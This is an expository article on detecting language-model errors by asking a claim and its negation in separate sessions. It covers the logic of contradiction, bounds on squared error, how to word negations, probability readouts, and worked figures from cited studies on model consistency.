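# Checking a Language Model's Answer Against the Negated Question: Does a Contradiction Mark an Error?

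## What the check is and what a failure proves

A language model's wrong answers usually read as fluently as its right ones. One easy way to look for errors is to ask the model about a claim and then, separately, about its negation, which is the statement that is true exactly when the claim is false. For example, a user asks, "Is it true that Sydney is the capital of Australia?" and then, in a new session that carries nothing over from the first, "Is it true that Sydney is not the capital of Australia?" The correct answer to one of these questions is yes, and the correct answer to the other is no. If the model answers yes to both or no to both, one of its answers is wrong, and the user can tell this without knowing any Australian geography.

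The separate sessions matter because in a single conversation the model could fit its second answer to its first. Imel and Qin (2026) point out in *Do "True" and "False" Add Up to One?* that nothing forces the two answers to agree across sessions. Separate sessions also resemble ordinary use. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) ask a model one question per session because in practice questions come from different users who share no context.

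The idea comes from software testing. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) dealt with programs whose output is hard to check, such as one that finds the shortest route through a large network. A tester who can't easily confirm that a route is the shortest can still run the program again from the destination back to the start. If the network has no one-way links, the two distances must match. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applied the same reasoning to machine-learning models in chess, forecasting and legal judgment, where people can't determine the right answer or don't know it yet. One of its checks compares a model's probability for an event with its probability for the event not happening.

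### The four answer pairs

Two yes/no questions have four possible pairs of answers. The table lists the errors in each pair, first for a false claim like the one about Sydney and then for a true one.

| Answer to the claim | Answer to the negation | Do they fit together? | Errors if the claim is false | Errors if the claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | yes | none | both answers |
| yes | no | yes | both answers | none |
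| yes | yes | no (affirming both) | the answer to the claim | the answer to the negation |
| no | no | no (rejecting both) | the answer to the negation | the answer to the claim |

Exactly one of the two statements is true, so the correct answers are one yes and one no. If the model answers yes to both or no to both, it fails the check, and exactly one of its answers is wrong. If it passes by answering yes to one and no to the other, its answers are either both right or both wrong.

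The check cannot show which answer is wrong. If a user doesn't know the capital and gets yes to both the question and its negation, they have no more logical reason to distrust the first yes than the second. Similarly, Fluri and colleagues say that when forecasts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but nobody can know beforehand which.

The argument gives a lower bound on error rates. Each failed pair contains one wrong answer, so if 40% of a model's pairs fail, at least 20% of all its answers are wrong, counting both wordings. The bound doesn't show how the errors divide between the claims and the negations, and a user normally cares only about the claims.

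This all holds only if the second statement is a true negation of the first. "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and "Melbourne is the capital of Australia" cannot both be true, but both are false, so a model that rejects both is correct. The permitted answers matter too. Allen, Chhikara and colleagues (2025), in *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations*, asked models in one prompt whether they could verify an answer to a factual question, and in another whether they could refute it. Answering no to both signals a lack of knowledge, not a contradiction. On items from GPQA, a set of hard science questions, three large models from 2024 and 2025 contradicted themselves 30.1% of the time by both verifying and refuting the answer, and did neither 11.0% of the time.

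### What a deviation guarantees

A model can also return a probability, for instance by stating one. Write p for the probability it gives the claim and n for the probability it gives the negation. The complement deviation is

d = p + n − 1.

The value of d is zero when the two probabilities sum to 1, positive when they sum to more, and negative when they sum to less. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) gives the example of a system that judges whether a claim has support. For the same case, it assigns a probability of 0.7 to the statement that the claim has support and 0.6 to the statement that it lacks support, so d = 0.3. Software that acts on any probability above 0.5 would accept both statements, and its next action would depend on whether the question asked about support or lack of support.

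The yes/no check and the deviation can disagree. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 also give d = 0.3, but a cutoff of 0.5 turns them into a yes and a no, which are consistent. Probabilities of 0.51 and 0.51 give a deviation of only 0.02, but the same cutoff turns them into two yeses, which contradict each other.

Working out how much error a deviation implies requires a measure of error for probabilities. The usual one is the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Lower is better. A forecaster who says 0.6 about something that does not happen scores 0.36. Because the differences are squared, forecasters get the best expected score by stating their real estimates. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) gives the example of somebody whose real estimate is 0.6,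 who expects a penalty of 0.24 when announcing 0.6 and 0.2425 when announcing 0.65.

Now let t be 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. The error on the claim is a = p − t, and the error on the negation is b = n − (1 − t). Adding them makes t disappear:

a + b = p + n − 1 = d.

So the two errors always sum to the deviation, whatever the facts are. For any two numbers, a² + b² = (a + b)²/2 + (a − b)²/2, and the last term cannot be negative. Hence

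a² + b² ≥ d²/2.

With 0.7 and 0.6 the guaranteed total is 0.3²/2 = 0.045. The actual totals are much larger:

| | If the claim is true | If the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error on the claim (0.7) | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Squared error on the negation (0.6) | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Total after moving the pair to 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.405 | 0.605 |
| Reduction | 0.045 | 0.045 |

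The last two rows show why d²/2 matters, although it is a loose bound. The total squared error is at least d², or 0.09 here, because p and n lie between 0 and 1, so one error is never positive and the other never negative. An unsure model has some squared error even when its answers are consistent. For example, answers of 0.7 and 0.3 give a total of 0.18 if the claim is true. But an error of d²/2, or 0.045 here, is avoidable. Subtracting half the deviation from each probability gives 0.55 and 0.45, which reduces the total by exactly d²/2 whether the claim is true or false. Imel and Qin derive the same identity for the average of the two answers, where the reduction is d²/4.

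This is the simplest case of an old result. Bruno de Finetti began the study of forecasts that another forecast would outscore however the facts turn out. Predd and colleagues prove, for a family of scoring rules that includes the Brier score, that a set of probabilities has such a rival exactly when it breaks the rules of probability. De Finetti also made the point with bets. If someone sells the model a ticket on the claim for 0.70 and a ticket on the negation for 0.60, and each pays 1 if its statement is true, the seller collects 1.30 and pays out exactly 1, for a certain profit of 0.30.

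The guarantee covers the total squared error over both answers, so the error on the answer the user wanted can still rise. Moving the claim's probability from 0.7 to 0.55 reduces its squared error from 0.49 to about 0.30 if the claim is false, but raises it from 0.09 to about 0.20 if the claim is true. *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (Kato, 2026) proves a related limit for probabilities that should match long-run frequencies. It shows that a lower bound on the error of a set of linked questions cannot be attributed to any one of them without assumptions about the others.

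### Why passing proves little

A model that assigns a probability of 0.98 to "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and 0.02 to its negation has a deviation of zero. Its total squared error is 1.92, close to the maximum of 2. The check misses any false belief for which the model's answers are consistent under both wordings. Kato writes that an error in a coherent belief, however large, "leaves no trace". Andrews and Sarkar describe a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150% and whose probabilities are perfectly consistent.

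A model that answers 0.5 to every question also passes every time, though its answers carry no information and its Brier score is 0.25. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked inside language models for a signal that assigns a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one. Assigning 0.5 to both meets that requirement but is useless, so they had to add a second term to their training objective that rewards confidence. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, note that constant forecasts of 50% also satisfy some other consistency checks. A model that answered yes or no by tossing a coin would pass half the time.

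*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied errors that models repeat when asked the identical question many times, which are closely related to firmly held errors. It called an error self-consistent when 15 sampled answers all had the same meaning as the model's wrong default answer. The study covered nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes, now some generations old. Errors that varied from sample to sample were much rarer in the larger models, but self-consistent errors were about as frequent or slightly more so.

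Tan and colleagues then tested detectors by their AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, a detector that measures disagreement among samples reached 0.88 on the varying errors and 0.46 on the self-consistent ones. However, a model that gives the same wrong answer fifteen times might still contradict it when the question is negated. The result therefore shows that self-consistent errors exist and persist in larger models, but not how many of them the negated question would miss.

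Chen and colleagues described the same asymmetry in programs that verify other programs' output, where a rejected output is definitely incorrect but an accepted one may still be wrong.

### What logic leaves open

People who run the check usually want to use it as an error flag, a signal that marks the model's answer to the original claim as suspect without requiring the right answer. Nothing so far shows that a failed check is a good flag for errors in that answer.

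Kato constructs a case in which a model fails the check on every question even though all its original answers are correct. The model gives each true claim probability 1 and each false claim probability 0, but always gives the negation 0.5, so the two probabilities in each pair miss summing to 1 by 0.5. If half the claims are true, the model is also calibrated, which means that its stated probabilities match how often things turn out true. A developer's assurance that a model is calibrated therefore doesn't rule out failures on every question. If the answer to the negation is always right instead, every contradiction in a yes/no pair means that the original answer is wrong.

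Precision and recall describe where a real flag falls between these cases. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that are flagged. Suppose two models each get 100 of 1,000 claims wrong. The first also gets 10% of the negations wrong, independently of whether it got the original claim wrong. The second has mostly settled errors. It also gets the negation wrong for 90 of its 100 wrong claims, so those pairs of answers are consistent. It has trouble with the word "not" too, and gets the negation wrong for 200 of the claims it answered correctly.

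| | Independent errors | Settled errors |
|---|---|---|
| Failed pairs | 180 | 210 |
| Wrong original answers among them | 90 | 10 |
| Precision | 50% | 5% |
| Recall | 90% | 10% |
| Error rate of original answers whose pair passes | 1.2% | 11.4% |

The flag is an excellent sign of error for the first model but misleading for the second, where an original answer is more likely to be right if its pair fails the check than if it passes. Both models are fully consistent with the logic of the four answer pairs.

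This matters in practice because a system can withhold flagged answers. Coverage is the share of questions it still answers. The first model would keep a coverage of 82% and remove nearly all its errors. The second would keep 79%, but its error rate would rise. In their GPQA test, Allen and colleagues withheld verdicts for either contradictions or admissions of ignorance, and the large models' coverage was 58.9%.

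Whether the original answer is wrong more often when it contradicts the answer to the negated question than when the two are consistent, and by how much, is an empirical question. Published detection rates bear directly on it, as does the number of contradictions that arise because the model handles negation poorly.

Comparisons between whole models do not show whether a contradiction marks an error in a particular answer. Andrews and Sarkar ranked 15 models on forecasts of stock returns and found that the more coherent ones also tended to have better Brier scores, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Paleka and colleagues measured violations of the negation check using a metric based on guaranteed betting profit. Across forecasting systems, the correlation between these violations and Brier scores was 0.60 on questions from prediction platforms and −0.36 on questions built from news articles.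 A better model may well be both more consistent and more accurate, but its errors may still occur in the pairs that pass the check.

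## How to word the negation

A failed check is evidence about a model only if the second question negates the first. Otherwise, a model that answers both questions correctly can appear to contradict itself.

### Forms of the second question

Suppose a medical trial can have a positive, negative or inconclusive result, and the claim is "The trial's result was positive." The table shows the usual ways to ask about the opposite.

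| Form | Second question |
|---|---|
| "Not" | Is it true that the trial's result was not positive? |
| "It is false that" | Is it false that the trial's result was positive? |
| Opposite word | Is it true that the trial's result was negative? |
| List of the other possibilities | Is it true that the trial's result was either negative or inconclusive? |
| Verify and refute | Can you verify that the result was positive? In a second prompt: Can you refute that the result was positive? |
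| Forecast | For "Will the trial report a positive result by 30 June 2027?": Will 30 June 2027 pass without the trial reporting a positive result? |

Inserting "not" changes the sentence least, but it must negate the main verb. The negation of "The author who won the prize lives in Oslo" is "The author who won the prize does not live in Oslo." Negating "won" instead gives "The author who did not win the prize lives in Oslo," which is about somebody else. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, generated negated questions by rule and used grammar-parsing software to keep "not" out of phrases that only identify the subject.

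Putting "It is false that" before a claim negates the whole claim, which helps when it is unclear what "not" applies to. "The bridge did not collapse because of the flood" can mean that the bridge still stands or that something else brought it down. "It is false that the bridge collapsed because of the flood" is true in both cases. But a "yes" to this wording means the original claim is false, which is easy to mix up when scoring.

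Swapping in the opposite word doesn't negate the question in the trial example, because an inconclusive result is neither positive nor negative. It does work when every case fits exactly one of the two words, as with "valid" and "invalid". However, *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that accuracy differs dramatically depending on whether the same negation is written as a prefix or as "not", so a set of question pairs should use one form throughout.

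A list of alternatives avoids negative words, so comparing it with the "not" form helps show whether "not" causes the trouble. The list has to be complete. Li and colleagues begin every question with a paragraph that defines the three possible labels and states that exactly one applies. Lists also seem harder to write. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write simple complements and sets of alternatives for existing forecast questions. A judge model approved 1,580 of the 1,581 complements but only 369 of the 404 sets.

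With the verify-and-refute prompts, only a yes to both counts as a contradiction.

To check the answer to an open question, the user first has to turn it into a full statement and then negate that statement. Negating the question itself doesn't work, because "What is not the capital of Spain?" has countless correct answers. MetaQA, the detector in *Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models with Metamorphic Relations* (Yang, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2025), works this way. Its prompt for writing negations gives "Baseball is not the most popular sport in Japan" as one correct negation of "Baseball is the most popular sport in Japan". The prompt also includes a warning against "making a different statement" instead of contradicting the original.

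### Pairs that only look like negations

Two statements are contraries if they can't both be true but can both be false, like "the soup is hot" and "the soup is cold". They are subcontraries if they can both be true but can't both be false. A model can therefore be right to reject both contraries or affirm both subcontraries. But if it affirms both contraries, for example by calling the same soup hot and cold, or rejects both subcontraries, at least one of its answers is wrong. Coherent probabilities sum to at most 1 for two contraries and at least 1 for two subcontraries.

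| Fault | Claim | Faulty second statement | When correct answers look contradictory | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrary | The soup is hot. | The soup is cold. | The soup is lukewarm: no, no | The soup is not hot. |
| Scope of "all" | All the wells contain arsenic. | All the wells do not contain arsenic. | Only some do: no, no, if the second means "none" | At least one well does not contain arsenic. |
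| Scope of "some" | Some patients recovered. | Some patients did not recover. | Half recovered: yes, yes | No patients recovered. |
| Presupposition | The firm has stopped paying dividends. | The firm has not stopped paying dividends. | It never paid any: no, no | Rewrite both: "The firm paid dividends in the past and does not pay them now" and "The firm never paid dividends in the past, or it pays them now." |
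| Vague term | The city is large. | The city is not large. | The standard for "large" shifts between sessions: either pair | In the 2020 census, the city had more than one million residents / had one million or fewer. |
| Missing date | Ms Ito is the mayor. | Ms Ito is not the mayor. | The two answers refer to different years: yes, yes | On 1 March 2026, Ms Ito was the mayor / was not the mayor. |
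| Third outcome | Will the home team win? | Will the away team win? | The match is a draw: no, no | Will the home team fail to win? (A draw or a cancelled match counts as yes.) |

Contraries are easy to miss because the natural test is whether both statements could be true. In *Coverage Under Contradiction*, Abrishamchian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a model write negated claims for a document-search benchmark and required only that a claim and its negation could not both be true. In their example, the claim that a child's white blood cell count "will return to normal" becomes the claim that it "often remains elevated". If the count occasionally stays high, both claims are false. Their requirement is enough for a benchmark that needs conflicting documents, but the contradiction check also requires that the two statements can't both be false.

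Models, like writers, have trouble with the scope of a negation. Truong, Cohn and colleagues (2022), in *Not another Negation Benchmark*, built a test of negation that covers only part of a clause, with annotations for words like "all" and "some". Language models of the time did worse on it than on existing negation tests. A model used to check question pairs may therefore miss a negation with the wrong scope.

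A question can also become vague when somebody rewrites it. Paleka and colleagues give their checking model an example in which one question defines an epidemic as more than 15 infections per 100,000 people over two consecutive weeks, and the other defines it only as a disease that quickly reaches many people. The example comes from a different consistency check, but the same mismatch would ruin a negation pair.

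Forecast questions usually have a short title and a longer set of rules for deciding the outcome, and the two can disagree. For example, Paleka and colleagues used a question from the forecasting site Metaculus titled "Will SpaceX land people on Mars before 2030?" Its rules accept a landing up to 31 December 2030 and also require a spacewalk on the surface. If someone negates only the title, a landing in mid-2030 with a spacewalk would resolve both questions as yes. The negation therefore has to reverse the full rules. The deadline also belongs in the title or rules, because Paleka and colleagues show the forecaster only those, not a date stored in a separate field.

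Conditional forecasts have a third possible outcome because the question is void if the condition isn't met. One of their examples asks whether the space industry's annual revenue will exceed $1 trillion by the end of 2027, given that the Democrats win the House of Representatives. The negation keeps the condition and asks whether revenue will not exceed that amount. Changing the condition to the Democrats not winning the House creates a different question, and its probability and the original's don't have to sum to 1.

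### Double negatives and leading questions

Negating a word that is already negative creates a double negative. One of the labels in Li and colleagues' test is "contradiction", meaning that a hypothesis is definitely false, and a model could read "the label is not contradiction" as saying that the hypothesis is true. A second set of items had the answers yes, no and maybe, which Li and colleagues renamed affirmative, negative and inconclusive to avoid asking "is the label not no?" They then repeated their analysis without the labels "contradiction" and "negative". Double negatives didn't always do harm. When Li and colleagues read the next-token probabilities of Qwen3.8-27B, an open-weight model, its deviations were smallest on those two labels. It makes sense to report such items separately to see whether the double negative affects the results.

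If the claim already contains "not", the user should delete the word instead of adding another. For example, the negation of "The drug is not safe for children" is "The drug is safe for children." This rule conflicts with prompts like the one in Seo, Moon and Lim (2025), *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, which instructs a model to add "not" exactly once and to avoid double negatives. That prompt also requires the result to agree with real-world facts. Taken literally, this requirement rules out every correct negation of a true statement, so anyone who borrows the prompt should leave that line out.

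Leading questions cause a different false alarm. Somebody who believes Sydney is the capital of Australia will answer yes to both "Is Sydney the capital?" and "Isn't Sydney the capital?" Those answers agree, but a program that treats the second question as the negation of the first will record a contradiction. "Is the label not X?" carries the same risk, so Li and colleagues ask "Is it true that the label is not X?"

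### How to validate the pairs

When real contradictions are rare, even a small share of faulty pairs can account for many of the recorded failures. Suppose 50 of 1,000 pairs (5%) are contraries to which the model correctly answers no twice, and the model contradicts itself on 57 of the other 950 (6%). The check then records 107 failures, 50 of which come from bad wording. That share would be higher for a more consistent model, which would produce fewer real contradictions but the same 50 false ones.

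Published error rates for automatically written negations range from almost zero to about a fifth. The lowest comes from Yuan and colleagues, whose judge rejected one complement in 1,581. They also reviewed 50 approved pairs by hand and found no faults. If a share p of the approved pairs were faulty, the chance of drawing 50 good ones would be (1 − p)⁵⁰, which falls to 5% when p is 0.058. So, with 95% confidence, the fault rate among approved pairs is at most about 5.8%. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 299 pairs without a fault.

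Seo and colleagues kept a pair only if three judges all passed it, and then read all 1,950 remaining pairs themselves. They still found 27 nonsensical or factually wrong items and two double negatives, or about 1.5%. All three judges were GPT-4o at different randomness settings, and GPT-4o had also written the negations, so the judges probably tend to miss the same errors, including those GPT-4o makes when writing negations.

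Yoon and colleagues had a much higher rejection rate. Their judge, GPT-5.6 Luna, checked each negated question for grammar, for a single clear reading, and for whether the negation covered the whole original proposition (its scope). It rejected 17.1% of 126,756 items. Only 1.0% failed on grammar, but 16.9% failed on scope, and 84% of those used "never", which adds a claim about all times. Every example came in four versions, with "not", "n't", "never" and "by no means", so roughly 57% of the "never" versions failed on scope, against about 3.5% of the others. The judge was probably too strict, since it was harsher on "never" than three of the researchers who rated 240 items, though they disagreed with one another about scope on 23% of them. For a yes/no check, it is simplest to avoid "never".

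Human annotators also disagreed about the negations in Abrishamchian and colleagues' benchmark. Two of them rated 120 pairs, and one found a genuine contradiction in 90%, the other in 78%. Half of the sample came from pairs that an automatic measure had marked as doubtful or failing, so these figures don't give the error rate for the whole benchmark. Two models, asked whether both claims could be true, gave the same verdict about 53% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.05, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. One model's verdict is therefore weak grounds for keeping a pair. It may help to ask the checker, human or model, to describe a situation in which both statements are true and another in which both are false, because a concrete situation is easier to judge than a bare verdict.

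A more direct test uses a sample of questions with known answers. Someone writes down the correct answer to each question without looking at its partner, and any pair whose answers aren't one yes and one no is faulty. The sample needs both true and false claims, because the test misses contraries if every claim is true and subcontraries if every claim is false. For example, "The soup is hot" and "The soup is cold" are contraries, but when the soup is hot, the first is true and the second is false, so the pair passes.

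Before the model answers, the user should remove any items that remain ambiguous. If the user inspects only the failed pairs and removes the badly worded ones, badly worded pairs that happened to pass stay in the count, and the failure rate is too low.

### Separate sessions or one conversation

Asking both questions in one conversation is cheaper, but it can hide the contradiction. Suppose a model says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and is then asked the negated question in the same conversation. It will probably say no, to match its first answer. Both answers are wrong, but they agree, so the pair passes the check. In a new session, the model might have said yes to the negated question, and the contradiction would have warned the user. Yang and colleagues check each variation of an answer independently to reduce bias from earlier outputs.

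Li and colleagues sent ten related questions about an item to Jev, a closed model that returns probabilities instead of text. They sent the questions either separately or in one request, shuffled and with labels that didn't reveal how they were related. The average absolute complement deviation was 0.064 in both cases. That is reassuring for Jev, but it is little evidence about how a chat model would behave, since a chat model writes its second answer after its first.

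Putting related answers side by side can help correct them at a later stage. Yuan and colleagues trained a model to revise related forecasts using the reasoning behind each, which improved the Brier score by 9.3% and cut the squared violations of the negation rule by 89%. A baseline using a language model without this training removed every violation, but its Brier score was 4% worse than that of the original forecasts. Agreement reached this way is poor evidence of accuracy, so the user should record the separate answers before revising them.

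### A short procedure

1. Write the claim as a full statement, with a date and a number in place of any vague word. Split claims that join two facts with "and".
2. Ask "Is it true that ...?" about the claim, and the same about the claim with "not" on its main verb. If the claim already contains "not", delete it. With "all", "some" or a presupposition, use the repairs in the table.
3. Try to imagine a case in which both statements are true, and one in which both are false. If either exists, rewrite the pair.
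4. For a forecast, reverse the full rules and state how a draw, a cancellation or an unmet condition counts.
5. Have a person, or a model other than the one that wrote the negations, check the pairs. Drop the disputed ones before running the test, and report how many there were.
6. Try the wording on true and false claims whose answers are known.
7. Send each question in a new session with memory switched off, using the same instructions, documents and answer options for both.

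## How to read the two probabilities, and how far current models deviate

A readout is a way of getting a probability for a claim from a language model. Three readouts are common, and they can give different probabilities for the same claim, so a model may look consistent with one readout and inconsistent with another.

### Three readouts

A language model writes one token at a time (a token is a word or part of a word), and before each one it computes a probability for every token it could write next. The first readout uses these next-token probabilities. The user ends the question with "Answer with one word: yes or no" and reads off the probabilities for the first word of the answer. They add up the probability of "yes" in all its spellings, such as "Yes" and "yes" with a space in front, and do the same for "no". Then they divide:

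p = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

The same steps for the negated question give n. Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, favour this readout because it needs only one pass through the model per question and no random sampling. The readout still varies a little in practice. *From Model Choice to Model Belief* (2025) reports different values for the same prompt from run to run on OpenAI's service, even at temperature 0, the setting at which a model picks its words least randomly.

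Dividing P(yes) by P(yes) + P(no) hides how much probability went to other words. Suppose "yes" gets 0.03, "no" gets 0.01, and the remaining 0.96 goes to openings like "It depends". The result is 0.75, which looks like a fairly confident yes but rests on only 4% of the probability. A low P(yes) + P(no) is a reason to distrust the result, so the sum is worth recording for each question. This method also measures the probabilities before the model has reasoned about the question, and the first word doesn't always match the answer the model would go on to write. Some providers don't return token probabilities at all.

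The second readout asks the model to state a number, for instance "Give a probability for each answer." It works with any chat model and lets the model reason first. Its main fault is that models use very few numbers. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) had six models answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model's three most common numbers made up 78% to 92% of its ratings. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave exactly 100 on 68.4% of questions, and only 79% of those answers were correct. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right from wrong answers somewhat better for every model. The paper studied confidence in an answer, not the probability of a claim, but the same clumping matters here. If a model nearly always states 0.05 or 0.95, its two numbers will usually sum to 1, 1.9 or 0.1. The deviation from 1 is then either zero or 0.9, which hides smaller doubts.

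The third readout asks the identical question many times and takes the share of yes answers. It can include the model's reasoning without asking for a number. However, the share depends on the temperature. For one-word answers, if the odds of yes are p/(1 − p) at temperature 1, they become that value to the power 1/T at temperature T. Take a model whose next-token probabilities are 0.7 for the claim and 0.6 for the negation:

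| Temperature | Share of yes, claim | Share of yes, negation | Deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With 0.7 and 0.4 instead, the deviation is 0.1 at temperature 1 and vanishes at temperature 0. The model is the same throughout.

Sampling also requires many calls. With 20 samples per question and true shares of 0.7 and 0.3, the standard error of the deviation is about 0.14. Reducing it to 0.03 takes roughly 470 samples per question. More samples don't help if the model nearly always returns its most likely answer. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B named only two places in 300 calls that each asked for one destination for travellers from a given airport, but listed 35 in a single call that asked for the whole distribution. The share of yes answers can therefore be 0 or 1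 even if the model would give a more moderate probability when asked for one.

None of the three readouts is the correct one. *Empirical Characterization of Inference-Time Elicited Probability Transformations in Large Language Models* (2026) compared stated and next-token probabilities for GPT-5.2 and Llama 3.3 70B on hard science questions. The patterns were similar, but the next-token values scattered more and were moderately offset. Because the check adds two probabilities, a small offset on one question can double in the deviation.

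### One model, two readouts

Li and colleagues measured how much the method of reading out a probability matters when the questions are the same. In 100 of their 160 items, the task was to decide whether one sentence makes another definitely true (entailment), definitely false (contradiction) or neither (neutral). In the other 60, the task was to decide whether passages from a medical paper support a yes, no or inconclusive answer to the research question. Each item had three possible labels, which made 480 pairs of the form "the label is X" and "the label is not X". Li and colleagues gave the pairs to the closed model Jev and to Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning mode off. For Qwen, they recorded both the next-token probabilities and the probabilities the model stated.

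| | Jev | Qwen, next-token | Qwen, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute deviation | 0.064 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Mean signed deviation | +0.054 | −0.264 | +0.054 |
| Pairs that deviate by more than 0.1 | 19.0% | 66.5% | 11.9% |
| Affirms both | 31 pairs | 4 pairs | 47 pairs |
| Rejects both | 1 pair | 196 pairs | 10 pairs |

Qwen's two readouts err in opposite directions. Its next-token probabilities mostly sum to less than 1, and it rejects both statements in 196 of the 480 pairs. Its stated probabilities tend to sum to more than 1, and when those answers contradict each other, they usually affirm both statements. By the bound from the four answer pairs, at least 21% of the next-token answers are wrong, compared with at least 6% of the stated answers. Much of the contradiction therefore depends on the readout, so a report that the model contradicts itself in 42% of pairs is incomplete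 unless it names the readout.

Clumping also affects the stated probabilities. They deviate by more than 0.1 less often than Jev's, but their average deviation is about twice as large. Of Qwen's 960 stated answers, 70% were either 0.05 or 0.95, so a pair that didn't sum to 1 was usually far off.

Mohammad and Hasan count a violation only when the two probabilities sum to more than 1. That suits their task, in which the premises may prove neither a claim nor its negation. But when either the claim or its negation must be true, this measure would give a perfect score to all 196 pairs in which Qwen rejected both.

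Li and colleagues checked several other explanations, including repeat noise, the variation in answers to an identical question. They sent every question to Jev twice and calculated what the average deviation would be if this noise were Jev's only inconsistency. This noise floor was 0.013, about a fifth of the measured 0.064. For Qwen's next-token readout, repeats of 20 items gave a floor of 0.006, against a measured 0.293. Low probability on "yes" and "no" didn't explain Qwen's deviation either. The median sum of the two was 0.968, and dropping every pair with a sum below 0.8 left the average deviation at 0.292.

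Double negatives don't explain the result either. Without the two labels that produce them, Qwen's next-token deviation rose from 0.293 to 0.385, while Jev's fell slightly, from 0.064 to 0.057.

The word "not" might still be the problem, so we can test this by listing the alternatives instead. Exactly one of the three labels applies to each item, so whichever label is right, coherent probabilities must average 1/3 for the three claims and 2/3 for their complements. The table shows how far the models' averages are from these values.

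| | Claim (target 1/3) | Complement with "not" (target 2/3) | Complement as a list (target 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | +0.047 | +0.007 | −0.043 |
| Qwen, next-token | −0.095 | −0.169 | −0.232 |
| Qwen, stated | +0.009 | +0.046 | not measured |

The first two columns add up to the mean signed deviation. Qwen's next-token readout gives the complement too little probability when it is phrased with "not" and even less when it is phrased as a list. Using the list instead of "not" raises the average deviation from 0.293 to 0.343. Part of that rise may come from poor readings, since Qwen puts less than 0.8 of the probability on "yes" and "no" for 30% of the list questions. Among pairs with good readings, the average deviation is 0.278. Either way, most of the deviation remains without the word "not", which fits a general lean towards "no" better than a failure to understand negation. Qwen's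 stated numbers suggest the opposite, since almost all of their excess comes from the negated questions. Jev's lean comes mainly from the claims.

The usefulness of deviations as an error flag also depends on which answers they fall on. Jev's deviations are smaller when its answer to the claim is more confident. They average 0.142 when it gives the claim a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and 0.018 when that probability is at most 0.1 or at least 0.9. Of its 31 double affirmations, 22 fall in that middle range, so a user could have identified most of them as doubtful from the first probability alone. Qwen's next-token deviations hardly depend on confidence, averaging 0.296 in the least confident group and 0.272 in the most confident. On the label "entailment", Qwen gives the claim an average probability of 0.11, which implies 0.89 for the negation, but it gives the negation only 0.42.

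That pattern should make a user cautious about blaming the original answer. Two-thirds of the claims in this test are false by construction, so "no" is usually the right answer to the claim. When a model answers "no" to both the claim and its negation, the mistake may well be in the answer to the negation. Li and colleagues didn't report how often the deviating pairs contained a wrong answer to the claim.

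Jev and Qwen's next-token readout largely agree on which labels are likely, with a rank correlation of 0.87, but the sizes of their deviations have a correlation of only 0.18. If deviations mainly marked hard questions, two systems with such similar judgments should deviate on more of the same questions. Qwen's deviations may partly reflect difficulty, since they were larger on sentence pairs that 100 human annotators had disagreed about (a correlation of 0.45). For Jev, this correlation was 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero.

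The study covers one open-weight model with reasoning switched off, one closed model and one wording of each question. Its figures may not apply to other models, or even to Qwen3.8-27B with reasoning switched on.

### Setting a threshold

A raw deviation combines at least three things: noise, the model's usual lean, and effects specific to the question. Only the question-specific effects can single out a particular answer. The lean shifts all pairs in the same direction, so it can't show which of them contains an error.

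Suppose a user has 300 pairs and asks all 600 questions twice, each time in a new session. The calculation has three steps.

1. Measure the repeat noise. For each pair, subtract the deviation in the second pass from the deviation in the first. Say the average size of this difference is 0.034. Dividing by √2 gives a noise floor of 0.024, because the difference contains the noise of two passes. If the noise is roughly normal, multiplying the floor by 1.25 gives its standard deviation, 0.03.
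2. Average the signed deviations over all 300 pairs. Say the result is −0.12, so the model's two probabilities typically sum to 0.88.
3. Subtract that average from the deviation of each pair, and compare the remainder with the noise.

Here are four of the pairs, with first-pass probabilities:

| Pair | Claim | Negation | Deviation | Remainder | Remainder in standard deviations of noise | Yes/no check |
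|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.62 | 0.25 | −0.13 | −0.01 | 0.3 | passes |
| B | 0.45 | 0.42 | −0.13 | −0.01 | 0.3 | fails (rejects both) |
| C | 0.80 | 0.21 | +0.01 | +0.13 | 4.3 | passes |
| D | 0.70 | 0.48 | +0.18 | +0.30 | 10 | passes |

The answers in pair B contradict each other only because both probabilities lie just under 0.5, and the user could already tell from the 0.45 that the model was unsure. Pair B deviates exactly as much as pair A and almost exactly as much as the average pair. Pair D passes the yes/no check but is the furthest from the model's usual behaviour. Pair C looks nearly perfect only if the user doesn't subtract the lean.

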